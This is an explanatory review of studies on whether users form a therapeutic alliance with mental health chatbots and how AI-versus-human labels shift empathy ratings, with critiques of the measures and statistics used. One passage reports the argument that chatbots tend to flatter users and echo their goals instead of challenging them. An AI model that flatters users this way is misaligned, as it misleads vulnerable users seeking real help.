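In 1979 the psychologist Edward Bordin divided the alliance into three parts: agreement between client and therapist on goals (what the client hopes to change), agreement on tasks (the steps that should lead there), and a bond of trust and liking. If Ruth, the nursing student, saw a counselor, they might agree on sitting the exam without panic as the goal and weekly timed practice as the task. The bond would show when Ruth admitted that she had skipped a week. Tong, Lederman and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps*, note that Bordin wrote of a person seeking change and a "change agent", who need not be a health professional. They suggest that an app could fill the change agent's role.

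The Working Alliance Inventory–Short Revised (WAI-SR) has 12 statements, four for each part of Bordin's theory. People usually rate each statement from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"), and the score is the mean rating.

| Part | About a therapist | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | I believe my therapist likes me | I believe Woebot likes me |
| Goal | My therapist and I collaborate on setting goals | Woebot and I collaborate on setting goals |
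| Task | What I am doing in therapy gives me new ways of looking... | What I am doing with Woebot gives me new ways of looking... |

Woebot was an app that delivered cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) gave its users all 12 statements in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) did the same with users of a rival app, Wysa, in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. Both chatbots used replies that staff had written in advance, so the results predate CBT chatbots that generate their own text. The table gives shortened versions of the statements and the mean answers.

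| Statement | Part | What agreement presupposes | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sessions make it clearer how I could change | Task | There have been enough sessions to learn from | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Our work gives me new ways to see my problem | Task | The chatbot has dealt with this user's problem | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Our work will help me change as I want to | Task | The exercises suit the changes the user wants | 3.28 | 3.62 |
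| We are working on my problem in the right way | Task | There is a shared way of working | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| We set goals together | Goal | The chatbot asks about goals and can revise them | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| We work toward goals we both agreed on | Goal | An agreement exists and guides later conversations | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| We agree on what I should work on | Goal | The chatbot has a view of what matters | 3.45 | 3.83 |
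| We understand which changes would be good for me | Goal | The chatbot knows the user's situation | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| It likes me | Bond | The chatbot can like someone | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| We respect each other | Bond | Respect goes in both directions | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| It appreciates me | Bond | The chatbot can value someone | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| It cares about me even when it disapproves | Bond | The chatbot can care, and can disapprove | 3.54 | 3.86 |

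The task statements transfer best from therapists to chatbots, because an exercise can help whether a person or a program suggests it. Answering them still requires some shared history. Woebot's conversations lasted five to ten minutes and users answered within five days of starting, which may be why the statement about learning from the sessions had the lowest mean in both studies.

Most of the goal statements describe events that can be checked in a transcript, such as the chatbot asking what the user wanted, the two agreeing on a goal, and later conversations returning to it. If none of these happened, users who agree with the statements must have something else in mind. For example, someone who downloads an anxiety app to become less anxious may reasonably feel that the app shares that goal.

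The bond statements are difficult to apply because they attribute feelings to the chatbot. After the same pleasant conversation, a user who thinks software can't like anyone might answer 1, or read "likes me" as "talks as if it likes me" and answer 5. Mutual respect had the highest mean in both studies, perhaps because a scripted chatbot never interrupts or belittles anyone. The statement about disapproval fits chatbots even less well. For a client, it describes care that has lasted through some friction, which a user can't judge in a chatbot that never disapproves.

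People will answer such questions even when they have no relationship to describe. In a 2022 experiment, *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression*, participants saw excerpts from an online program that mentioned a contact person, then filled in a 12-item version of the inventory about this person, with whom they had never interacted.

### When the task and goal items do not fit

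A trial of Fido, a Polish CBT chatbot on Facebook Messenger, illustrates these problems. In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) recruited 81 young adults with mild symptoms of depression or anxiety in 2022. Half received Fido for two weeks and the other half received chapters from a self-help book. The researchers translated the WAI-SR into Polish and reworded the phrases that presupposed a human therapist, but still considered the task and goal items less relevant. Fido doesn't set goals or tasks with users, who decide as they go along which exercise to try. The researchers therefore reported the bond score alongside the total.

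The predicted score was at least 4, but the total was 2.71, with a bond score of 3.25. The eight task and goal items must therefore have averaged about 2.4. That average is hard to interpret. Some users may have expected Fido to discuss goals and legitimately marked it down when it didn't. Others may have found the statements meaningless and chosen a low number because no answer fit. A "not applicable" option would have separated the two groups.

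The total also correlated at 0.79 with answers to a single question about how much of the time people had felt understood, and at 0.77 with how acceptable they found the program. Feeling understood may well strengthen an alliance, so some overlap is natural. But a halo effect would produce the same correlations, and in that case researchers would learn little more from the 12 alliance items than from the single question.

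### The claim of human-level bonds

Darcy and colleagues drew their sample from 177,212 people who had registered with Woebot in two periods between November 2019 and August 2020. The app invited them to complete the questionnaires three to five days after registration, and 36,070 did so in time. Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 new Wysa users in December 2021 and analyzed 1,205 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Both teams compared their bond scores with published figures for CBT with human therapists.

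| | Woebot | Wysa | Individual therapy | Group therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36,070 | 1,205 | 88 | 26 |
| Bond score | 3.84 | 3.98 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Total score | 3.36 | 3.64 | Not compared | Not compared |
| When they answered | Within 5 days of first use | Within 5 days of installing | Later in treatment | Later in treatment |

The Woebot study's five authors all worked for Woebot Health, and two of the Wysa study's four authors worked for Wysa. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but Woebot Health doesn't share its data, which it treats as proprietary. Outside researchers therefore can't check, for instance, whether the answers to the 12 questions form the three expected groups.

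The average user who answered leaned toward agreeing that Woebot liked them, even though Woebot regularly reminded users that it was a robot. This challenges the common assumption among critics that people wouldn't form a bond with software that lacks empathy. Much more evidence would be needed to show that the bond was as strong as one with a therapist.

### Why similar averages do not show equal bonds

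Neither team tested the differences statistically. The mean of 4.0 for individual therapy comes from 88 patients with a standard deviation of 0.78, so its standard error is about 0.08. Woebot's mean is 0.16 lower, and a 95 percent interval for this gap runs from about zero to 0.32. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no gap to one of 0.4 standard deviations. More Woebot users would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small therapy sample. To show that two means are practically equal, researchers must decide in advance how large a gap they would consider negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

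The human benchmark varies between patient groups. The group-therapy figure comes from people treated for chronic tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. Beatty and colleagues also cite bond scores of 3.6 from 24 patients with depression and 4.1 from 73 others. A chatbot scoring anywhere between 3.6 and 4.1 would be "comparable" to some form of human care. The cutoff for a high bond in both papers, 3.45, also comes from the tinnitus study.

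Bond scores may also be inflated because people who dislike an app are probably less inclined to fill in its questionnaire. The Woebot analysis includes about 20 percent of eligible users. How the other 80 percent would have answered is unknown, but if their average bond score had been 3.0, the mean for everyone would have been about 3.2. The 1,205 people in the Wysa sample were 1.8 percent of those invited, although this figure also reflects the exclusion of people without symptoms. Therapy samples have a similar problem, since clients who leave after one bad session never reach a questionnaire in week four.

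The mix of ages in a sample can also affect its average bond score. When Karkosz and colleagues split Fido's users at the median age, the younger half had an average bond score of 3.59 and the older half 2.79. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, this gap of 0.80 is five times the gap between Woebot and individual therapy. A fair comparison needs people of similar age, with similar problems, who would have accepted either a chatbot or a therapist.

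It is unclear whether the difference in timing raises or lowers the scores. A high score after five days might be impressive because there has been so little time to build a relationship, but there has also been little time for anything to go wrong. By week six, a client may have been challenged, misunderstood or kept waiting, and a bond score of 4 after those experiences may reflect a stronger bond.

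Suppose a researcher solves all these problems by randomly assigning people to a therapist or a chatbot and questioning both groups in the same week. The two averages could still differ in meaning. For each item, the expected answer is

answer = intercept + loading × strength of bond

Measurement invariance requires each item to have the same loading and intercept in both groups. For example, clients with a bond strength of 4 might answer all four bond items at 4. Chatbot users with a weaker bond of 3.5 might answer three items at 3.5 but rate mutual respect at 5 because the chatbot has never been rude. Their average would be about 3.9, almost equal to the clients' score despite the weaker bond. An invariance test would reveal the problem, because the users' answers on respect are higher than their other answers would predict.

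The test requires each person's answers to each item. Darcy et al. and Beatty et al. compared their users with published averages for therapy patients, which aren't enough to run the test.

As with the Chinese ratings of PETS, even a successful test could miss a shift that affects every item equally. If chatbot users judge by a lower standard and add half a point to all four items, their average rises from 3.5 to 4.0 and matches the clients' average. To detect such a shift, researchers could ask people who have both a therapist and a chatbot to rate each and explain their answers aloud.

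Finally, the comparison covers only the bond, the part of the alliance on which both chatbots scored highest. Woebot averaged 3.25 on goals and 2.99 on tasks, and Wysa averaged 3.62 and 3.33. In Bordin's theory, someone who feels liked but has no agreed plan has an incomplete alliance.

### Questionnaires made for apps

D'Alfonso and colleagues (2020) called swapping "therapist" for "app" in alliance questionnaires convenient but unsatisfactory, because it can't account for what is distinctive about digital help. Several research groups have tried to improve on this approach, some starting before that paper appeared.

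| Scale | Starting point | Items | Structure | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mARM | Agnew Relationship Measure | 25 | Five intended dimensions, mixed fit in German | 0.91 for the German version |
| DWAI | Working Alliance Inventory | 6 | Two items each for goal, task and bond | 0.85 in total, but 0.40 for task |
| WAI-I | WAI-SR | 12 | Two factors | 0.89 for bond, 0.93 for tasks and goals |
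| MM-DTA | Experiences of app users | 39 | Five dimensions | Described as reliable |

The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM, 2018) is adapted from a different alliance questionnaire, whose dimensions are bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative. Its developers interviewed mental health staff and users of an app for people who had experienced a first episode of psychosis. They revised 16 items, removed four that had no sensible equivalent and added one comparing the app to having a member of one's care team in one's pocket. In a German translation from 2023, the factor model's error was acceptable at 0.07, but its comparative fit index was 0.87, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Despite the high alpha, there is therefore some doubt about whether the items form five groups.

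The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (DWAI) is much shorter. According to Tong and colleagues, its developers seem to have picked two items for each part of the alliance and changed "therapist" to "app" without a formal scale-construction procedure. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 survey of 536 users of meditation apps, mainly Headspace and Calm. The results raise some concern about the DWAI's internal consistency. Alpha was 0.85 for all six items, 0.77 for goal, 0.68 for bond and only 0.40 for task.

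Short scales tend to have a low alpha, so it helps to compare the correlations between items instead. For two items, r = alpha / (2 − alpha), which gives about 0.25 for the two task items. For all six items, the formula from the first section gives a mean correlation of about 0.49. The two task items therefore correlate less strongly with each other than the average pair of items on the whole scale. Items from different parts of the alliance correlate about as strongly as items from the same part. In this sample, the DWAI seems to have measured users' general opinion of the app, and a separate task score would be mostly noise.

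The direction of the scale also varies between studies. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, describes a version of the DWAI in which 1 means "strongly agree", so lower scores indicate a stronger alliance. Adams and colleagues used the opposite order. Anyone who compares averages from two studies without checking the direction of each scale could get the result backward.

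In the Working Alliance Inventory for guided Internet interventions (WAI-I), the bond items concern the psychologist who supports the patient online, and the task and goal items concern the program, as described in *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*. In *The Working Alliance Inventory for guided Internet interventions (WAI-I)*, Gómez Penedo, Berger and colleagues tested two- and three-factor models on the answers of 223 patients with mild to moderate depression. The evidence supports two factors, with tasks and goals combined. An Italian translation used in *Self-Criticism in Preventive Guided Self-Help Interventions* (2026) had alphas of 0.84 and 0.82.

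With this division, users don't have to rate whether software appreciates them, but the WAI-I has no bond items for a chatbot that works without a psychologist. A researcher who changes "psychologist" to "chatbot" in the existing bond items is applying items about a human to software, as happened with Woebot, and can't rely on the WAI-I's validation.

*Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)* (Tong, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) presents the most thorough redesign, based on people's experiences of mental health apps. *Digital therapeutic alliance in the context of unguided mental health apps* (2025) lists the scale's five dimensions as flexibility, self-initiative, emotional experiences, openness and goals. Tasks and bond no longer appear under those names. The developers tested the scale with 542 users of mindfulness apps and in a 30-day study of 58 people. They report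 that it is reliable and agrees with related measures. They also examined whether it is distinct from other constructs and whether it predicts anything, but they do not claim either as a strength.

The more a questionnaire reflects what is special about digital help, the less useful it is for comparing a chatbot with a person. An item about being able to get help at any hour suits an app, but it would lower the score of a therapist with weekly appointments, however good the relationship. The MM-DTA may turn out to be a good way to compare two apps, but it can't show whether either one matches a therapist.

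### An invariance test within digital programs

Luo, Bugatti and colleagues (2022) ran an invariance test in *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, but not between chatbots and therapists. They analyzed a trial in which 145 highly educated adults used MyCompass, an online CBT program, for seven weeks. One group of 57 used the program alone. Two groups of 44 also exchanged messages with a clinician, one by text and the other by video.

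The researchers recognized that mechanically rewording the Agnew measure would be a problem, because one item would have become a statement that the program seems bored or impatient with the user. They kept only four items that users and experts had judged suitable in earlier interviews. These covered whether people felt friendly toward the program, had confidence in it, could express themselves openly to it and found it supportive. None requires the program to have feelings or covers agreed goals.

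They then fitted three increasingly strict models, the last of which required equal loadings and intercepts in all three groups. The strictest model fitted very well in week 1, with an error of 0.00. Luo and colleagues also accepted it for week 7, and making the models stricter did not make the fit reliably worse. But the error that week was between 0.10 and 0.13 in all three models, above their own limit of 0.08. With groups this small, the test could also have missed moderate differences.

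The study supports comparing how people with and without a clinician's help rate the same program, since every participant rated MyCompass rather than the clinician. Comparing ratings of "my therapist" with ratings of "my chatbot" is much harder because the target changes. Luo and colleagues say that alliance with a program may differ from alliance with a clinician and that the comparison needs further research.

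### Adapt the concept or replace it?

Defenders of the concept can point out that therapists also form bonds partly through professional technique. Therapists keep their own lives largely out of the conversation, and some types of therapy call for a closer relationship than others. Taylor, D'Alfonso and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?*, drawing on interviews with 13 people who had used STOP, an app for paranoia. Some called the app friendly or felt a loss when their access ended. Another said that a therapist, unlike an app, could challenge the status quo.

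The study found five themes and matched four of them to Bordin's bond, goals and tasks. The fifth was flexibility, meaning the app was available when people wanted it, including when staff were not. People felt more allied with the app when they made progress toward a goal of their own, even though they had never agreed on one with the app. If that is right, goal items should measure whether the app serves the user's purpose and omit the word "agreed".

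The interviews are weaker evidence that Bordin's three parts apply to apps. Taylor and colleagues based their interview questions and part of their coding scheme on his theory, and they acknowledge that this steered them toward finding his categories. STOP users also read short stories and fill in missing words rather than talk with a chatbot. Some of the 13 interviewees may have used the control version, which looked the same but left out the treatment, and the interviewers didn't know who had used which version.

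In Xu's diary study, 26 university students used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each between September 2022 and May 2023. They kept screenshots of important moments and gave weekly interviews. Xu deliberately used no alliance questionnaire, on the grounds that existing ones may miss early or momentary feelings toward a chatbot that remembers little. Eighteen students reported a bond or a "light bond" with at least one chatbot, and eight reported none.

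The students also differed in whether they liked Woebot leading the conversation or preferred to lead it themselves, as Wysa allowed. An average can hide such differences. Ratings of the statement that Woebot appreciates the user had a mean of 3.73 in 2021 and a standard deviation of 1.36, a wide spread on a five-point scale. A company that reports only the mean might be describing a mild attachment that few of its users have. Reporting how many people chose each answer would be more informative.

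Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, want to stop using the word "alliance" for most chatbots. They argue mainly that agreement means little if one party never disagrees. Good therapists challenge their clients, which sometimes strains the relationship, and repairing the strain can strengthen it. Chatbots tend to flatter users and avoid confrontation, so apparent agreement on goals may only be the chatbot repeating the user's goals back, and the bond a user feels may only be the impression of being on the same side.

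The proposal replaces the alliance with a "digital therapeutic nexus" that has three levels. An informational system answers questions, such as how to sleep better. A supportive system responds to feelings and asks follow-up questions but avoids confrontation. A transformational system draws on the user's history, challenges the user when appropriate and repairs the relationship afterward. Researchers would first use a checklist to classify a series of conversations, then give people an adapted alliance scale, preferably the mARM, only if the conversations reached the third level. Cadena and colleagues place all current systems at the first two levels.

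The rule is too strict if taken literally. One sign of the third level is that the user becomes uncomfortable when challenged and the discomfort is later resolved. Many people benefit from a calm course of therapy without any such episode, and researchers still ask them about the alliance. The rule would also stop researchers from using an alliance scale to show that a flattering chatbot has a weak alliance, which is one of the more useful things the scale could do. The claim about which level current chatbots reach is empirical and can go out of date with each new model. Cadena and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist still needs validation.

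Looking at the conversations first is still a good idea, including for researchers who want to keep Bordin's concept. Before using the goal items, they can read a sample of transcripts to see whether the chatbot and its users ever discuss goals. For Fido, this would have shown that the items had little to refer to.

A company that wants to compare two versions of its chatbot can use the mARM or the MM-DTA, provided it checks their structure in its own data. If it wants to compare the chatbot with therapists, it needs items that make sense for both, such as whether the help suits the person's goals and whether the person can speak openly. It also needs new answers from therapy clients, because the published averages can't replace them.

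## Separating the response from the belief about who wrote it

People who rate a chatbot and a therapist usually know which is which. A difference between the scores may come from what each one said, or from what the raters already believed about machines and people. The label effect is the change in ratings of the same text when researchers say that an AI, rather than a human, wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, reports that readers tend to rate AI text as more empathic than human text, but tend to rate a text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it.

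### Crossing the real author with the stated one

Suppose Ruth's university collects two replies to her message about the failed exam, one from a chatbot and one from a counselor. It randomly divides its readers into four groups. One group sees the chatbot's reply under the chatbot's name, and another sees it under the counselor's name. The other two groups see the counselor's reply under the same two names. This 2×2 design crosses the actual author with the stated author.

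The main effect of the actual author is the average difference in ratings between the chatbot's text and the counselor's text, averaged over both stated names. Any claim that one reply is better written must be based on this effect. The main effect of the stated author is the average difference in ratings between the two names. The wording can't cause this difference, because readers see the same wording under both names. The interaction shows whether the difference between the texts depends on the stated name.

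A company comparing two versions of its own chatbot should care most about the interaction between the AI label and the version. If the label lowers every reply's rating by 0.3 points, the comparison is still fair. But the label might lower version A's ratings more than version B's, for instance because A talks about having feelings. Then which version gets higher ratings could depend on whether readers know an AI wrote the replies.

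### The doctors' answers and ChatGPT's

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used this design with 65 patient questions from the 2023 Reddit study in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians'. Each of 1,454 online participants read one question, imagined having asked it and rated one answer from 1 to 5. The study reused the original answers, so its results apply to ChatGPT as it was in 2023 or earlier. The table shows the mean empathy ratings.

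| | Labeled chatbot | Labeled physician | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text | 3.30 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Physician text | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| Content difference | 0.97 | 1.07 | |

The content made an average difference of 1.02 points, more than three times the label's 0.30. The gap between the texts was nearly the same under both labels, and Ruben and colleagues found no reliable interaction between content and label.

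A study with only truthful labels would have compared 3.30 with 2.58 and reported a lead of 0.72 for the chatbot. This is the content difference minus the label difference (1.02 − 0.30), but readers could not work out either part from the 0.72 alone. If the chatbot's text had been only 0.30 points better, the truthful comparison would have shown a tie. A similar pattern appeared in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Messages from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written to them. With accurate labels, the two sources scored about the same, according to Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

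The size of the content difference in the medical study is less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate comparison, Ruben and colleagues report mean empathy ratings of 3.25 for the chatbot's answers and 2.60 for the physicians', a gap of only 0.65. The chatbot's answers scored above 3.25 under both labels, so the two analyses can't have averaged the same ratings in the same way.

The published effect sizes are also easy to misread. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside, and it was 0.60 for the actual author. But the test had 59 degrees of freedom for error, and a test on 1,454 individual ratings would have about 1,450. The researchers seem to have analyzed averages for each patient question, which removes most of the disagreement among readers. The 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that authorship explains 60 percent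 of the differences between individual ratings.

### A thousand missing participants

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analyzed only 59 percent of them. The others had failed an attention check, summarized the patient's question inaccurately or forgotten who had supposedly written the answer. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label.

If the original groups were equal in size, the researchers kept about 79 percent of the people who saw the physician label and 38 percent of those who saw the chatbot label. They may have assigned more people to the physician label. But if the exclusions caused the imbalance, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. People with strong doubts about chatbots may be more likely to remember the chatbot label. Others may have forgotten it because the answer sounded so much like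 a caring doctor's, and their high ratings would then be missing. Either would make the label effect look larger than it was. The comparison of the texts is safer because those groups were similar in size, with 721 people reading chatbot text and 733 reading physician text.

In their first experiment with relationship advice, Festor and colleagues lost 31 percent of participants because they couldn't recall their instructions, and the label had no reliable effect on any rating. In a second experiment with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon, and failures dropped to 17 percent. Advice labeled as human then scored higher on overall quality (3.91 against 3.60) and on sharing the other person's emotions (3.41 against 3.08). The label's effects on recognizing emotions and wanting to help did not meet the researchers' strict threshold. So an experiment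 may find no label effect only because few people noticed the label.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by analyzing all participants according to the label they were assigned, whether or not they remember it. They can then report the result for participants who remembered the label as a second analysis.

### Five ratings or one impression?

Participants in the medical study also rated the quality of the information, how much they would like a doctor to respond this way, how much they trusted the response, and how good it was. The four groups ranked in the same order on all five ratings.

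| Rating | Average content difference | Average label difference |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Quality | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Liking | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Goodness | 0.99 | 0.28 |

A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would an answer that really was better in all five respects. Research assistants who didn't know who had written the answers found more emotional validation in ChatGPT's, but also more biomedical information and far fewer signs of hurry. A better test would include some answers that are warm but medically wrong and others that are curt but correct. If readers still rated each answer's empathy and quality similarly, a halo effect would be the likely reason.

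In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 participants read advice that ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted and a physician had edited. They rated it as more empathetic and reliable when the label named a human physician rather than an AI, but the label did not affect how easy they found it to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as evidence against a general halo effect. Readers may also judge clarity so easily from the text itself that their opinion of the author hardly matters.

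Ratings can reflect events that have little to do with the system's character. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), participants who did better in a task tended to rate the agent they had worked with as more benevolent. Someone whose problem resolves itself during a chat may likewise rate the chatbot as more caring.

The research assistants coded 13 features of each answer, such as reassurance, personalized listening and structure, which allows another check on what the empathy ratings reflect. Ruben and colleagues combined these codes into a few broader components, which explained 62 percent of the variance in empathy ratings for the physicians' answers but only 22 percent for ChatGPT's. With so few texts, chance alone would produce part of each figure, and the usual correction lowers them to about 60 and 17 percent.

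The similarity of ChatGPT's answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. Hardly any of them seemed hurried, so hurry could not explain much of the difference in their ratings. But they varied more than the physicians' answers in how much they validated emotions, and their average empathy ratings varied about as much as the physicians' did. Readers must have been responding partly to something the coders had not recorded, or to the patient's question. So a company can't assume that one chatbot reply scores higher than another because it contains more reassurance.

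### When the problem is the reader's own

Participants in the medical study only imagined being the patient, whereas those in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) described their own emotional experiences. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the replies, and the researchers told people that either a human or an AI had written them. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human, and felt better after reading them. This held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Since an AI wrote all the replies, the results show the effect of the label but not how AI text compares with human text.

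*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, reports that the label's effect also depended on the type of empathy. Ratings were almost the same under both labels when the AI focused on understanding what the person felt, but the human label raised them when the AI focused on sharing the feeling or caring about the person.

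Many participants turned down an immediate AI reply and waited for a human one, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or even weeks. Some chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, with no reply. Since they would receive no text, they can't have been hoping for a better one.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, independently repeated one of the nine studies as a class project, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. Of 348 people recruited, 272 remained after exclusions. The label effect replicated, with mean empathy ratings of 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Both effect sizes are inexact because a ceiling effect may hide part of the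 difference when averages are so close to the maximum, and because both studies removed extreme ratings, which are mostly low when most ratings are near the top of the scale.

Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated a reply labeled as human as less empathic the more they suspected that an AI had helped write it. Zhao expected the same result but reports no significant interaction between suspicion and label. That interaction measures whether suspicion matters more under one label than the other, while the original finding concerns only replies labeled as human. For those replies, Zhao's published coefficients imply that empathy ratings drop by 0.31 points for each standard deviation of suspicion, with a standard error of about 0.15. This drop is just large enough to be statistically significant, so the replication supports the original finding more than Zhao's write-up suggests.

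It is still unclear whether people suspected an AI before the reply felt hollow to them. Nobody randomly assigned them to be suspicious, so a reply that felt hollow could have made them suspect an AI.

The label effect also appears when people judge replies to someone else's experience. Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed people pairs of such replies, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, either unlabeled or correctly labeled. GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings over writers chosen for their compassionate replies was 0.65 points on a five-point scale without labels and 0.27 with them. Its lead over trained volunteers from a crisis line fell from 0.83 to 0.38. Correct labels cut the lead by more than half in both experiments but didn't reverse it.

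### Telling people what kind of chatbot to expect

Besides using a label, researchers can create an expectation by describing a chatbot's character before people use it, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) did with a mental health chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that the researchers told each of 310 participants either that the chatbot cared about their well-being, that it had no motives or that it would try to deceive them. Participants then talked with it for about half an hour. Half used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

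Of the people who read that the chatbot was caring, 88 percent believed it, compared with 79 percent of those who read a neutral description and 44 percent of those who read that it was manipulative. People who had read that it was caring rated its mental health advice higher. The descriptions had a larger effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the technology also mattered.

The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, it answered more positively, and the difference grew as the conversation continued. In a live conversation, a belief can therefore change the chatbot's replies as well as how people judge them. Experiments with fixed replies measure only the effect on judgment. Researchers who vary the label in live chats need to compare the transcripts too, or they may mistake a difference in what the chatbot wrote for a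 difference in how people saw it.

Such effects also occur with more recent models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A web page described the model either accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the description.

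Participants in the study by Morabito and colleagues rated usefulness and intelligence in writing and image tasks, so perceived empathy may respond differently. Still, companies rarely introduce two versions of a product in the same words, and a release note calling version B "our most caring assistant yet" might be enough to produce the whole improvement in the earlier example. Version B scored 0.4 points higher than version A on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 7 percent of the range. The average label difference in the medical study was 0.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 8 percent of the range.

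The direction of a label effect can depend on the question. In one experiment from Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, 499 people talked with the same GPT-4o chatbot about a bad encounter they'd had. Half believed they were talking with a trained worker from a support hotline. Afterwards, they all rated the support giver's empathy against their expectations, with 50 meaning "as empathetic as I expected". The average was 71.9 under the AI label and 65.5 under the human label.

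This doesn't contradict the studies in which the AI label lowered ratings. Before the chat, participants rated the capacity for empathy they expected of AI at 2.77 out of 7 and of humans at 6.18. A chatbot can easily exceed such a low expectation and still seem less empathic than a person. When a company asks users whether its chatbot "exceeded your expectations", the answers partly reflect how little they expected.

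The AI label can also have advantages. In a 2021 experiment, Raveendhran and Foulk had 600 people listen to a rude supervisor in a simulation and then to the same recorded message of support. Those who thought the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73) than those who thought it came from a coworker. Ruth, who hasn't told her family about the exam, might feel the same relief.

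### Is the label effect a bias?

Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention two possible reasons why people rate AI text lower once they know its source. Readers may be averse to AI or have legitimate doubts about a system that can't feel or care. The label effect is an error that researchers should remove if it comes from aversion, but if the doubts are legitimate, the source is part of what makes a response empathic.

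One reason to call it a bias is that the words are the same. If a reply helps Ruth see that one exam isn't her whole future, it does so whoever wrote it. Readers also seem to penalize AI involvement too broadly. Reis and colleagues accurately labeled some of their advice as the joint work of a physician and an AI, but people rated it no higher than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. When that assumption is false, the lower rating is based partly on a mistake about how the text was written.

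Some people object, however, that sympathy from a system without feelings is fake. A reader who accepts this objection has good reason to lower a rating after learning that an AI wrote the reply. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, a 2026 article, cites a philosophical distinction between expressing empathy and the mutual recognition and responsibility of a clinical relationship. Better wording can improve the expression of empathy, but it doesn't provide someone who recognizes the patient or takes responsibility for the advice.

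The results by type of empathy favor this second view, at least in part. Someone with a blanket dislike of AI should mark it down for understanding as well as for caring. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues mostly marked it down only for caring, as people would if they thought a machine could recognize a feeling but couldn't share it. In the medical study, the label had its largest effect on trust and its smallest on the quality of the information. That also makes some sense, because readers who can't check medical facts have to consider who is giving them.

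The same label effect may be an error on one item and a reasonable response on another. An author label should not change ratings of whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings. But readers need to know who wrote the reply to judge whether the writer cared, so hiding the label removes relevant information.

### When to hide the author and when to name it

Researchers should hide the author when they want to make a claim about the text, such as whether a chatbot acknowledges feelings more clearly than doctors do. Readers will still guess, so it helps to ask them who they think wrote it. This question should come after the empathy items because it might otherwise make readers suspect an AI. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot can tell everyone that it is an AI, but should hide the version names and introduce both in the same words. If the company can't control what people have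 heard, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring people's expectations and accounting for them in the analysis.

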